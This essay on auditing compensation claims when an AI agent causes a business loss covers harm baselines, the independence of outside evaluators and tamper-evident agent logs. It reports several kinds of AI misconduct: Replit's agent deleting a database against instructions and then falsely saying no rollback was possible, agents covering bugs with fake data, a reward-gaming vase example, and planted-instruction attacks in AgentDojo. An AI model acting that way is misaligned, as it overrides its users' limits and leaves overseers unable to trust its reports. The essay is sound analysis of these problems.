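Developers can also still influence when the new rule applies to them. Verra requires a project to switch at its next verification after the map for its region has been available for six months. Calyx Global reports that some projects could not wait for the maps or chose not to. Only three of the five projects seeking verification in Peru will use the new maps, and probably none of the four in the Brazilian states of Amazonas, Acre and Rondônia will. Some of the maps have also been late. Verra's *REDD projects in many major geographies now able to move ahead* gives a revised date of the third quarter of 2026 for Guatemala's map.

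The deeper problem is that VM0048 still predicts future deforestation from past deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues note that deforestation in jurisdictions without a project has differed from such predictions by as much as 100%. If regions join mainly when they expect deforestation to fall anyway, the new baselines will be too high on average. Swinfield and colleagues would rather credits were issued afterwards, using comparison areas observed over the same period. But West and colleagues had already pointed out in 2023 that somebody could deliberately damage the comparison areas to make a project look good.

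For AI agents, a central body might publish a standard figure for what a business loses each week it goes without its usual delivery slot. The body would need many similar claims to calculate that figure, and an average that included restaurants would undercompensate a bakery that sells most of its bread before eight in the morning. A published figure seems better suited to frequent small claims than to a first dispute at a single depot.

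### What an auditor needs to see

To rebuild the bakery's baseline, an auditor needs every tenant's slot history, because the bakery's own history cannot show whether the agent treated it differently from the other tenants. The auditor also needs the agent's logged reasons, the model version and instructions it was running under, and the bakery's books. Someone at the depot company also has to explain the records, preferably without a manager present.

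In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies and look at comparable material. These evaluators assess safety, such as whether a model might work against its developer's intentions, rather than compensation. Their contracts are examples of how much access a company grants to people who may embarrass it.

| Evaluator | What it may see | What it may publish |
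|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's risk assessment teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Its findings, without a veto, subject to narrow redactions that it may question in public |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The material for a narrow review of biological and chemical risks | Reports that Anthropic has approved |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and staff whom OpenAI selects | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable |
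| METR at OpenAI | Models and records from one large training run, with a further study still under negotiation | Its findings, with confidential material redacted |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Its findings, but no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Lessons from work done mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

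The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Most of the OpenAI terms come from documents quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware and office space, while Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months.

Critics say that OpenAI's arrangement falls well short of the "employee-like access" that its CEO, Sam Altman, promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships,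 and that evaluators may ask to speak to more people.

Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. That permission would be worth copying in a compensation case, because it would be useful for the bakery to read that "the depot company would not confirm why its agent changed the departure time."

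Redaction is a bigger problem for compensation than for safety. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which was separate from the new embedded work, METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up.

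A reader may be willing to trust METR about the pace of research, but a bakery that receives a figure of £5,200 a week with the workings blacked out can't check it any better than it could check the agent's £4,500. The auditor can show the bakery the workings in confidence, without publishing them, and replace the other tenants' names with letters.

Excluding customer data at Anthropic makes sense for a safety review, but in a claim like the bakery's, data about the operator's customers would be the main evidence. The depot company would hold much of that evidence anyway, so access to the model's developer would solve only part of the problem.

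### What makes an auditor independent

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. A month earlier, Anthropic had announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that the same announcement called pooled or government funding a better arrangement. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but it receives access to models and free use of them.

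Access can also create dependence, because an organisation that needs access to a few companies to do its work has a reason not to upset them. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, in The Indian Express, reports experts' concern that the companies choose their own evaluators. The newspaper's sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over publication as late as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

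An operator can pay for an audit of a compensation claim without compromising it. The party that caused the harm should arguably bear the cost, since a bakery that paid £3,000 to recover £4,000 would be left with only £1,000. But the audit may be biased if the operator can reward a low figure by choosing the accountant, holding back part of the fee, or offering more work next year. Forest carbon gives a reason to worry about such incentives, because Swinfield and colleagues note that the certification bodies, like the developers, had a financial incentive to produce more credits.

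An AI auditor raises a different question, because it might run on the same model as the agent. It would earn nothing from a low figure, but it could make the same mistakes. Suppose that two estimates of the bakery's weekly profit each have a typical error of $\sigma$ and that their errors have a correlation of $\rho$. If neither leans systematically high or low, the typical error of their average is

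$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

If two models' baseline estimates each have a typical error of £500, averaging the estimates reduces it to about £350 when the errors are uncorrelated, but only to about £490 when their correlation is 0.9. If both models also tend to treat the last four weeks as normal trade, the average will have the same bias, and their close agreement may make the wrong figure look more reliable. Switching to another company's model probably helps, but not much if that model reads only a summary the agent wrote.

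Human auditors will still need AI help with large logs, and that help can be unreliable. The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes their warning that these agents had much worse judgment than human researchers. One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

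The bakery and the depot company agree on one neutral accountant. A professional body nominates someone who has worked for neither of them, and the auditor who began the checks hands over the slot history. The depot company deposits the £3,000 fee before the work starts and cannot get the money back if it dislikes the result. The accountant chooses the method and the comparison tenants. The accountant may use AI to search the logs, but not the same model that runs the depot's agent, and checks a sample of the results by hand. Both sides see the full workings, so either can still pay an expert to look for mistakes.

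## Specifying the world without the harmful action

The accountant has the slot history, the agent's logs and the bakery's books, but "what the bakery would have earned without the agent's action" is still too vague to calculate. It doesn't specify what the agent would have done with the slots instead, when the imagined world diverges from the real one, or how much later information the calculation may use. These choices alone can change the payment by thousands of pounds.

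### What the agent would have done instead

An expert who removes a harmful act from history has to replace it with other conduct, called the substitute conduct here, because the depot's agent would still have had to send out the bakery's deliveries at some hour. Allen and colleagues describe the usual approach, which is to replace the defendant's unlawful actions with proper ones. Compensation covers the loss that a wrong caused, and companies may lawfully do many things that cost other people money. If the expert also removed those lawful actions, the defendant would pay for harm it had a right to cause.

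In one of the guide's hypothetical examples, a court finds a copier company's long-term customer contracts unlawful because they keep a rival out of the market. The rival's expert assumes a world with no contracts, in which the rival could bid for every customer. The copier company's expert assumes medium-term contracts, which the company says would have been lawful. The rival would then win far fewer customers, so the damages are lower. Both experts can calculate correctly and still disagree, because the choice between the two worlds is generally a legal question and their lawyers may have answered it differently.

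The defendant will be tempted to claim that it would otherwise have done the most damaging thing the law allowed, so an auditor should ask for evidence that it really would have.

In *Comcast Corp. v. Behrend*, the Supreme Court faulted a damages model for the opposite error, removing too much conduct. The cable subscribers who sued had four theories of how Comcast had harmed competition, and their expert estimated the combined effect of all four. The lower court then dismissed three of the theories. The expert acknowledged that his model could not isolate the damage from any one theory, so his but-for world still left out conduct that was no longer part of the case.

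### Default actions and default utilities

Researchers who wanted a definition of harm that AI systems could use ran into the same problem. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure the harm of an action after the outcome has become known. For a list of possible outcomes, their formula is

$$h = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar{a}} = y^* \mid a, x, y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar{a}, x, y^*) - U(a, x, y)\}.$$

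Here $a$ is the agent's action, $x$ the circumstances, $y$ the actual outcome, and $U$ a measure of how well off the person is. The default action $\bar{a}$ is the one the agent is assumed to have taken instead. For each outcome $y^*$ that the default might have produced, the formula multiplies how much better off the person would have been by the probability of $y^*$, given everything that did happen.

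The formula can't be evaluated without $\bar{a}$, and Richens and colleagues give no general method for choosing it. In their example, a disease kills half of those who go untreated, and a treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. A patient goes untreated and dies. If a doctor had a duty to treat the patient and did not, the default is the treatment, which would have given the patient a 60% chance of survival, so the doctor caused harm. If a bystander with no such duty did nothing, the default is doing nothing, and the harm is zero, even though the bystander behaved just as the doctor did and the patient died in both cases.

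An auditor should also notice that the zero in the harm formula stops possible gains from cancelling possible losses. Suppose the bakery earned £4,000 in a week when the default would have given it either £6,000 or £3,500, with equal probability. The harm is half of £2,000, or £1,000. But the bakery would have earned £4,750 on average, so its expected loss is only £750, which is the figure the loss formula for compensation uses.

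Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, start from a default utility $d$ instead, which is the level of well-being that the person could reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the person ends up below $d$ and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. A diner who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The companion paper *Quantifying Harm* (2022) sets the amount of harm at

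$$\min(d, u') - u,$$

where $u$ is the actual utility and $u'$ the utility of the better outcome. If several alternatives qualify, the largest difference counts.

The default utility therefore caps the harm. If the bakery earned £4,000 and would otherwise have earned £6,000, a default of £5,000 limits the harm to £1,000. A default of £4,500 limits it to £500, which is the depot agent's weekly offer.

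Each group found counterexamples to the other's approach. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor who prescribes the usual medicine to a patient, who then has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If the usual medicine is also the default action, the formula gives zero harm. Richens and colleagues would instead make no medicine the default, but an operator could exploit the formula in the same way by declaring its agent's routine behavior the default. Richens and colleagues, in turn, describe a thief who steals money from a man, whose colleague then gives him the same amount. The victim has as much money as before, so if that amount is the default utility, the theft counts as harmless.

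For compensation, the default action seems the better starting point because an auditor can check it against contracts, rules and logs. An auditor who must first decide what the bakery could reasonably expect to earn has nearly chosen the baseline already.

### A robbery that a second thief would have committed anyway

Richens and colleagues also discuss a standard puzzle about harm. Alice robs Bob of his golf clubs, and if she had not, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. Let $A$ and $E$ equal 1 if Alice or Eve robs Bob, and let $B$ equal 1 if Bob keeps his clubs. Then

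$$E = 1 - A, \qquad B = (1-A)(1-E).$$

In reality $A = 1$, $E = 0$ and $B = 0$. Setting $A$ to 0 makes $E$ equal 1, so $B$ remains 0. Bob loses his clubs with or without Alice, so under the basic formula she did him no harm, which hardly anyone would accept.

Richens and colleagues solve this by measuring only Alice's direct effect on Bob. They block her influence on Eve, so Eve does nothing, as in reality. With $A = 0$ and $E = 0$, Bob keeps his clubs, and Alice's harm is the value of the clubs. The definition used by Beckers and colleagues gives the same answer if the default utility is one at which Bob has his clubs, because its test of causation allows some facts to be held as they actually were.

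Both definitions pass, but only after someone decides which facts to hold fixed, and the equations don't settle that choice. In another pair of cases from Richens and colleagues, a thief takes $1 from a man before a second thief can take $2, and a sniper kills a captive to spare him death by torture. The two cases have the same causal structure, yet most people would blame the thief and excuse the sniper. Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the causal paths case by case lets the modeller tailor the result.

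Their own rule has the opposite fault of finding harm too easily, according to Richens and colleagues. Suppose an officer decides not to rescue a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried. If the imagined world keeps the second sharpshooter inactive, the rescue succeeds there, so the officer's decision counts as harmful even though the soldier would have died either way.

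A more usable test from damages practice is whether the backup cause was lawful. Allen and colleagues imagine a company that ruined a competitor through exclusionary contracts and anticompetitive acquisitions, either of which would have been enough. If both were unlawful, the expert removes both, and the damages equal the value of the business. If the acquisitions were lawful, they stay in the but-for world and ruin the business there too, so the damages are zero. The guide's example involves a single defendant, but the same test gives a sensible answer about the clubs. Neither thief had a right to them, so neither theft belongs in the but-for world. Otherwise each thief could point to the other and Bob would recover nothing. An operator may also simply assert that the loss would have happened anyway, and an auditor has to check that claim separately.

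### Agreeing on the alternative in advance

The parties would avoid much of this argument if they agreed on the substitute conduct before anything went wrong. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (Hao-Hsuan Chen, 2026) proposes this for insurance. (This is not the Chen who studied electricity baselines with Kleit.) The insurance contract pairs each action that has outside effects with a safe default, the least committing action that serves the same intent. For example, the agent would save a draft instead of sending an email, prepare a payment for approval instead of paying an invoice, and log a proposed deletion instead of deleting a database table.

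Before the agent acts, the system charges a toll for the extra risk:

$$c_t(a) = \rho_t\!\left(L^{\mathrm{do}(a)}\right) - \rho_t\!\left(L^{\mathrm{do}(a^0)}\right).$$

$L^{\mathrm{do}(a)}$ is the eventual loss if the agent takes action $a$ at time $t$, and $L^{\mathrm{do}(a^0)}$ is the loss if it takes the safe default $a^0$. In both cases the agent then follows the same fixed policy. The risk measure $\rho_t$ turns an uncertain loss into a single amount. If the toll is negative, the charge is zero. If the toll may exceed the agent's remaining risk budget, the system blocks the action, switches to the default, or asks a person.

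Chen mainly uses a risk measure that gives extra weight to large losses,

$$\rho(L) = \frac{1}{\gamma}\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{\gamma L}\right],$$

where a higher $\gamma$ means more caution. Take an action with a 10% chance of causing a £1,000 loss, and set $\gamma$ to 0.002 per pound. The average loss is £100, but $\rho$ is about £247. If the safe default costs £20 for certain, the toll is £227.

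If the operator could choose the default after seeing that toll, it could pick an alternative with an 8% chance of the same £1,000 loss, for which $\rho$ is about £206. The toll would fall to £41, although the action would be just as dangerous as before. Chen's contract therefore forbids the operator to select the default once it has seen the toll, and the companion paper *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists doing so among five ways an operator could game such a contract. An operator allowed to choose the substitute conduct after an accident could reduce compensation in the same way, by choosing something almost as harmful as what its agent did.

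A second paper by Chen (2026), *Insuring Every Action*, turns the idea into a fixed table.

| Class of action | Safe default |
|---|---|
| Reading data, adding records, small payments | The action itself |
| Changing existing records | A trial run that shows the change without making it |
| Destroying data | A log entry describing the proposal |
| Large payments | A draft that waits for a person's approval |
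| Commitments that bind outsiders | A pause while a person decides |

Chen tried the table in four settings, covering database changes, customer refunds, and recorded retail and airline tasks from a public benchmark. In a separate live test on a database, the system prevented losses with all three models when the risk budget was low. These experiments measured how much an agent could do with a given reserve of money, but did not test whether the defaults would make good baselines for someone the agent had harmed.

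The table has some gaps for that purpose. The toll on a small payment is always zero because the default is the payment itself, so the table would show no loss from a small payment sent to the wrong person. Changing the bakery's slot would probably count as binding an outsider, so the agent would have had to ask a person, and someone would then have to work out what that person would have decided. A contract could close this second gap by stating that the slot stays where it is until someone approves the change.

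The bakery is also not a party to the contract between the operator and its insurer. Fixing the default in advance prevents the operator from choosing it after the harm, but the operator and insurer could still agree on a default that suits them both. An auditor should give a contractual default more weight if the injured party accepted it or an outside body wrote it for all operators.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

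The simplest default is for the agent to do nothing, which suits a cleaning robot but not a car. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it stops acting. Starting the comparison earlier doesn't necessarily help, because the car may already be moving when the agent takes over from a human driver. They call designing safe baselines for such continuous tasks an open problem.

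If the default is a crash, almost anything the agent does looks like an improvement, and its operator owes nothing. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car detects a stationary car in its path and will hit it within 8 seconds. The system allows drivers 10 seconds to take over, so it does not alert Bob, the driver, and steers into the safety fence. Bob is injured, but less badly than he would have been in a collision.

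The manufacturer had given the system two options for such cases, doing nothing or hitting the fence. Hitting the fence left Bob better off than doing nothing would have. Bob says that if the system had alerted him, he could have swerved around the obstacle without injury. If an alert counts as an option, and Bob is as good a driver as he believes, the car left him worse off than it could have. The dispute is therefore about which options to consider, and the manufacturer should not be able to limit them through its own design choices. A competent driver, or another system that meets the safety standard, would be a fairer baseline than an empty driver's seat.

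The depot has a milder version of the same problem. There, "doing nothing" has to mean that the agent leaves the existing slots in place. If it meant that the agent assigned no slots, no tenant's deliveries would leave on time, and the bakery might earn less than the £4,000 it actually made.

### When the two worlds separate

The slot history also explains the late departures in the four weeks before the move. The agent had been giving some of the bakery's 5:00 slots to another tenant, so the bakery's deliveries had to wait until 5:40. The accountant must choose the departure point, when the but-for world separates from the real one. It could be the day of the move or the day four weeks earlier when the agent first gave a slot away.

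AI safety researchers have studied a similar choice while trying to stop agents from causing needless damage as they pursue a goal. Their method subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward when the agent changes the world relative to a baseline state. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) compare three such baselines in small simulated worlds. They write $s_t$ for the state of the world at time $t$.

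| Baseline | Compares the present with | At the depot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state, $s_0$ | The world when the agent began | The bakery's profit in the week the agent went into service |
| Inaction, $s_t^{(0)}$ | The present as it would be if the agent had never acted | This week's profit if the agent had never changed a slot |
| Stepwise inaction, $s_t^{(t-1)}$ | The present as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action | This week's profit if the agent had left last week's slots in place |

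The starting state is a poor baseline when things other than the agent's actions also change the world. An agent judged against that baseline has a reason to prevent changes unrelated to its actions, and a bakery would receive compensation for a fall in profit caused by a recession.

Choosing between the inaction and stepwise baselines is harder. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it reaches the end and breaks. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a change the agent made, and the penalty continues as long as the vase survives. The agent can collect its reward and then avoid further penalties by putting the vase back on the belt. Under the stepwise baseline, each action counts once, so the agent has no reason to put the vase back.

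In a compensation case, an agent that rescued the vase and then smashed it would owe nothing under the inaction baseline, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Suppose the depot's agent improved the bakery's slots, the bakery invested in a larger oven as a result, and the agent later took those slots away in breach of an agreement. Someone who set the departure point before the improvement would find no loss, so an earlier departure point is not always better for the injured party.

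The stepwise baseline fails in the reverse case, where an agent puts a safe vase on the belt. At that step the vase is whole whether or not the agent moves it, so the comparison shows no damage. When the vase breaks two steps later, the new comparison starts with it already on the belt, where it would have broken even if the agent had then done nothing, so no single step shows a loss.

Suppose the bakery earns £6,000 a week with its original slots, £4,500 with the late departures and £4,000 after the move. If the accountant restarts the comparison every week, the first week of late departures shows a loss of £1,500. In each of the next three weeks, an agent that did nothing would have left the departures at 5:40, so the loss is zero. The week of the move shows a loss of £500, and the following seven weeks show none. The losses total £2,000 over the 12 weeks, although the bakery is £22,000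 worse off.

Krakovna and colleagues partly repair this by running both worlds forward with an inactive agent and comparing the futures. Done this way, the late departures cost £1,500 in each of the 12 weeks and the move costs a further £500 in each of the last eight:

$$12 \times £1{,}500 + 8 \times £500 = £22{,}000.$$

The repair works only if the auditor counts every harmful step. If the auditor counts only the move, the total is £4,000, which is what the agent offered. So the agent's figure could be accurate for the move but leave out the agent's earlier conduct.

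Such forecasts can also count harm that never happens. Lindner and colleagues describe a shopping agent that opens the front door, which may let the wind knock over a vase indoors. The agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, even if it then closes the door. Similarly, if the depot's agent had returned the slots after a week, a 12-week forecast made on the first day would have overstated the loss. An auditor who arrives afterwards doesn't need the forecast, because the records show which slots the bakery had each week. It is simpler to set one departure point just before the first harmful act and follow the substitute conduct from there. This also gives the agent credit for repairing harm, unlike the stepwise baseline.

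The auditor still has to limit how far back to go, or the bakery could trace its troubles to a slot change from years ago. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, warn that reversing old changes can do serious harm because other people have since made decisions that rely on them. For the same reason, a but-for world that diverges early from the real one soon depends on guesses about what customers, rivals and staff would have done. A reasonable limit is the earliest act by the same agent that broke a duty to the injured party and could still have affected that party's profit in the disputed weeks.

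### Hindsight and later events

An auditor starts work knowing things that nobody knew at the departure point. Allen and colleagues warn that such hindsight can distort the decisions that experts attribute to people in the but-for world. In their example, shareholders sue a chief executive for wasting company money on acquisitions. The shareholders' expert assumes that the company would otherwise have paid the money out as dividends, while the executive's expert assumes that it would have spent the money on internal projects that were expected to be just as unprofitable. Years later, each side can look for the alternative that gives it the most favorable damages figure. The but-for world should reflect what the executive would have decided with the information available at the time of the acquisitions.

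The injured party's imagined decisions must also rely only on what it knew at the time. If a street festival brought a crowd to the bakery's neighbourhood in the seventh week after the move, the bakery cannot claim that it would have hired extra staff in the first week, unless it already knew about the festival. This rule may be easier to apply to an AI agent than to a chief executive, because the agent's logs can include a record of the information it had when it acted.

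Events that nobody in the dispute controlled need separate treatment. In another example from the guide, a house painter uses faulty paint that begins to peel after a month. The owner wants the cost of repainting. The painter replies that the hurricane that struck three months after the job would have ruined good paint too. The guide does not resolve the dispute.

Unlike Eve's robbery of Bob, the hurricane actually happened, and it would have struck whichever paint was on the house, so it belongs in both worlds. The loss depends on whether the owner had repainted before it arrived. If so, the storm made a second repainting necessary, whereas good paint would have meant only one. The loss is then the price of one repainting. If the owner had waited, one repainting was necessary in either world, and the loss is only two months with peeling paint.

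Experts disagree about whether later events should count. Allen and colleagues describe an estate agent whom a broker wrongly refused to take on. The agent's expert assumes that earnings would have kept growing at their earlier rate, while the broker's expert points to a later downturn in the property market. Allen and colleagues call this conflict between projections and later data one of the most common sources of disagreement about damages. The answer depends partly on the valuation date, the date as of which the expert values the loss, because the assessment depends on what the parties knew by then. In contract cases, it is typically the date of the breach.

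An early date protects the injured party from a payer that delays its offer until bad news arrives, but a late date measures the loss more accurately. For a loss that lasted eight weeks and has already ended, accuracy seems more important, as long as both sides agree on the date before they see how it affects the total. People in the but-for world then decide with the knowledge they had at the time, while storms, prices and roadworks happen as they really did, unless the agent's action caused them.

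### The bakery's but-for world

The bakery's agreement with the depot company reserves the 5:00 slots for the bakery and allows changes only with the bakery's consent, which nobody asked for. In the substitute conduct, the agent therefore leaves those slots alone. The same clause covers the slots that the agent gave away before the move, so the accountant sets the departure point at the first time it gave one away, four weeks before the move.

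The table shows the effect of this. It again assumes that the late departures caused all of the earlier fall in profit, and also that the move would have reduced profit to £4,000 with or without them.

| Conduct removed from the but-for world | Loss in the 4 weeks before the move | Loss in the 8 weeks after it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the move | £0 | £4,000 | £4,000 |
| Only the late departures | £6,000 | £0 | £6,000 |
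| Both | £6,000 | £16,000 | £22,000 |

The two separate losses add up to only £10,000. Allen and colleagues explain that when harmful acts can substitute for each other, removing only one understates the damage because the other still causes part of it. The agreement prohibited both acts, so the accountant removes both.

Moving the departure point back adds four weeks at £1,500 a week, or £6,000, to the claim. It also excludes those weeks from the reference period, leaving only the eight earlier ones. Before estimating anything, the accountant sends both sides a written statement of the substitute conduct, the departure point and the rule on later events, so that neither side can change these after seeing the estimate.

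## Securing records the agent cannot change

The accountant's written statement describes the but-for world, but the figures used in it have to come from records of what actually happened. Allen and colleagues begin a damages study with a clear account of the actual events, and US courts can exclude an expert whose testimony lacks sufficient facts or data. The depot's agent can edit many of the depot company's records, so the accountant looks for others that the agent could not have changed.

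### Sources outside the agent's reach

| What the auditor needs | Sources the agent cannot write to | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The state of things before the departure point | The signed slot agreement, van-tracking data, backups that a hosting company keeps under its own account | The oldest backup may be too recent |
| The agent's actions and permissions | Copies of the log that someone outside the operator holds, access records from companies whose systems the agent used | Nobody may have recorded an action in the first place |
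| The injured party's outcomes | Bank statements, card-payment totals, electricity meter readings, suppliers' invoices | Cash sales may be missing |
| Data on unaffected parties | Card-payment totals from other tenants, accounts of similar firms elsewhere | The agent may have affected the other tenants too |

An agent may be able to write or change records that another company stores. A haulier's booking system may contain only what the agent typed into it, whereas a tracker on the van records when the van left. A bank records the amount and date of a payment, but the payer writes the description. The auditor also needs a list of the accounts the agent could log in to, because an agent that can amend bookings may be able to amend old ones.

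Even a perfect record can mislead if someone arranged the events it measures, as the Rumford paper mill did.

### What Replit's agent said about the database

An agent's own account of a loss can be badly wrong even when the error doesn't benefit its operator. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs. Lemkin had told the agent to change nothing without permission. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

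The agent told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, which made a rollback to an earlier saved state impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's 19 July post reporting that the rollback had worked. According to SFist (2025), Replit later confirmed that a backup had restored the data and attributed the agent's statement to hallucination, meaning that the model had made it up. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that Replit's chief executive said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents.

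The false statement overstated the damage, so if Replit had used it to calculate compensation, the company would have paid for a permanent loss that had not happened. The loss could also have become permanent if Lemkin had believed the statement and given up on the data. Lemkin's company writes on SaaStr that the false information nearly prevented the recovery. Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that, in hindsight, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

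Lemkin also complained that the agent had covered up bugs with fake data and reports, and had filled a 4,000-record database with fictional people. Most of these details come from Lemkin's own posts, though Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion. Lemkin's account suggests that an auditor valuing a lost database should first check that its contents were real.

Investigators have also found agents altering records. An auditor can use an agent's explanation as a lead but should test it against something the agent did not produce, as the rollback tested the claim about the database.

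### How verifiable agent insurance protects a log

Bank and tracking records can't show everything an agent did inside its operator's systems. For that the auditor needs the agent's log, and some assurance that nobody has edited it. The verifiable agent insurance of Hua and colleagues offers a way to provide this. In their design, the provider is the company that develops and operates the agent, and the user is the person who gives it instructions. It works as follows:

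1. The provider registers a promise, which is a rule that a program can check. For example, an email assistant will write only to addresses on a given list. The provider also fixes the payout for breaking the rule.
2. The provider deposits at least one payout in escrow. A program on a public ledger, a blockchain that nobody can rewrite, controls the money.
3. While the agent works, recording software notes each call to a tool, the details the agent sent with it, the result, and any permission that the user gave.
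4. After every record, the software signs a checkpoint and sends it to the user. It also signs one before each tool call and holds the call until the user's software has stored it, so the provider can't run an action and leave it out.
5. The software posts hashes of the log to the ledger, by default after 10 new records or 30 seconds, and a final one when the session ends. A hash is a short code computed from data, and it changes if anyone alters the data.
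6. A user who believes that the agent broke the promise files a claim, with a bond and the newest checkpoint. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who recomputes the hashes and checks the rule.
7. If the agent broke the rule, the escrow pays the user and returns the bond. If it did not, the provider receives the bond. If the log is missing or does not match the hashes, the provider loses as though the agent had broken the rule.

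The signed checkpoints form a chain. If $T_n$ is the $n$th record, $H$ the hash function, and $\|$ means joining two pieces of data together, the checkpoint contains

$$h_n = H\big(h_{n-1} \,\|\, H(T_n)\big).$$

Each hash depends on the previous one, so altering the third record changes the third hash and every later one. A user who keeps only the newest checkpoint can therefore detect a change to any earlier record.

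Hua and colleagues filed 16 test claims on a live ledger. In two of them, the agent had written a file outside its permitted folder, and the provider had deleted the record of that write before posting any hashes. The verifier found no violation without the user's checkpoint, but the user won when the checkpoint was included. Hashes on a public ledger are therefore weak protection if the provider can edit the log before posting them, and someone other than the provider needs to hold a copy of the checkpoints.

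At the depot, the bakery should be among those who receive the checkpoints. The system sends them to the user registered for a session, and the bakery never gave the agent any instructions, so it would receive them only if the depot company registered it too. Neither delay nor expense would be a good reason to refuse, since recording with signed checkpoints added less than 80 milliseconds to each tool call and posting the hashes cost under one US cent a session.

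### How many violations it detects

Hua and colleagues tried the system on three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions meant to make an agent send them money or private data. In τ³-bench, agents handle requests from airline and retail customers under company policies. In ClawsBench, agents do office tasks in simulated workplace software. The researchers first used the records each benchmark already kept, then changed the τ³-bench and ClawsBench software to record more.

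| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Detected with original records | Detected with fuller records | False alarms in runs without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93%) | Not tested | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (18%) | 164 (60%) | 1 of 53 with either set of records |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (38%) | 3 (38%) | 3 of 51, then 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%) | 6.7%, then 7.4% |

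The 79.8% figure reuses AgentDojo's original results. Including AgentDojo also raises the overall rates, and its planted attacks have little in common with the depot's situation. τ³-bench is a closer match because its agents change customers' bookings and often need consent first. Much of the improvement on τ³-bench came from a new tool that the agent used to ask for approval, which left a record of the exact action the customer had approved. The bakery's agreement also requires consent, so a similar record would show whether anyone had given it.

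Most of the false alarms occurred because the user had given permission in ordinary language that the system could not interpret. In one case, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address, which was not on the approved list. An auditor who finds no approval in the log should read the messages before concluding that nobody gave permission.

The violation counts for τ³-bench and ClawsBench are uncertain because three AI models decided by majority vote which runs contained violations. Two people checked 30 runs from each benchmark, and their agreed labels matched the models' on 27 τ³-bench runs and 24 ClawsBench runs. The people found five violations in the ClawsBench sample, but the models had flagged only one of them. With so few violations, the ClawsBench detection rate is unreliable.

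### What a protected log cannot establish

The design assumes that the provider installs the recording software correctly wherever the agent can act, and that the records are true when made. It also assumes that the agent cannot bypass the software or forge a user's approval, that the ledger keeps working, and that the verifier follows the rules. Hua and colleagues do not assume that the provider will keep the records or hand them over honestly afterwards, and their checkpoints address that problem. A depot company that wanted to hide slot changes could still make them through a second agent that lacks the recording software.

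The system also can check only what appears in a tool call. If an agent runs a command that deletes files, the log can show whether the user approved the command, but not which files it deleted. A provider could also provoke violations in its own sessions and pay itself the reserve before real users claim it, although everyone could see on the ledger that the money was gone.

None of this produces a baseline. At best, a protected log would prove that the agent moved the bakery's slot on a certain day without consent. It would contain nothing about the bakery's customers or what they would have bought. The fixed payout avoids having to estimate the baseline. A payment does not prove that the agent did anything wrong, because the user is also paid when the provider loses the log.

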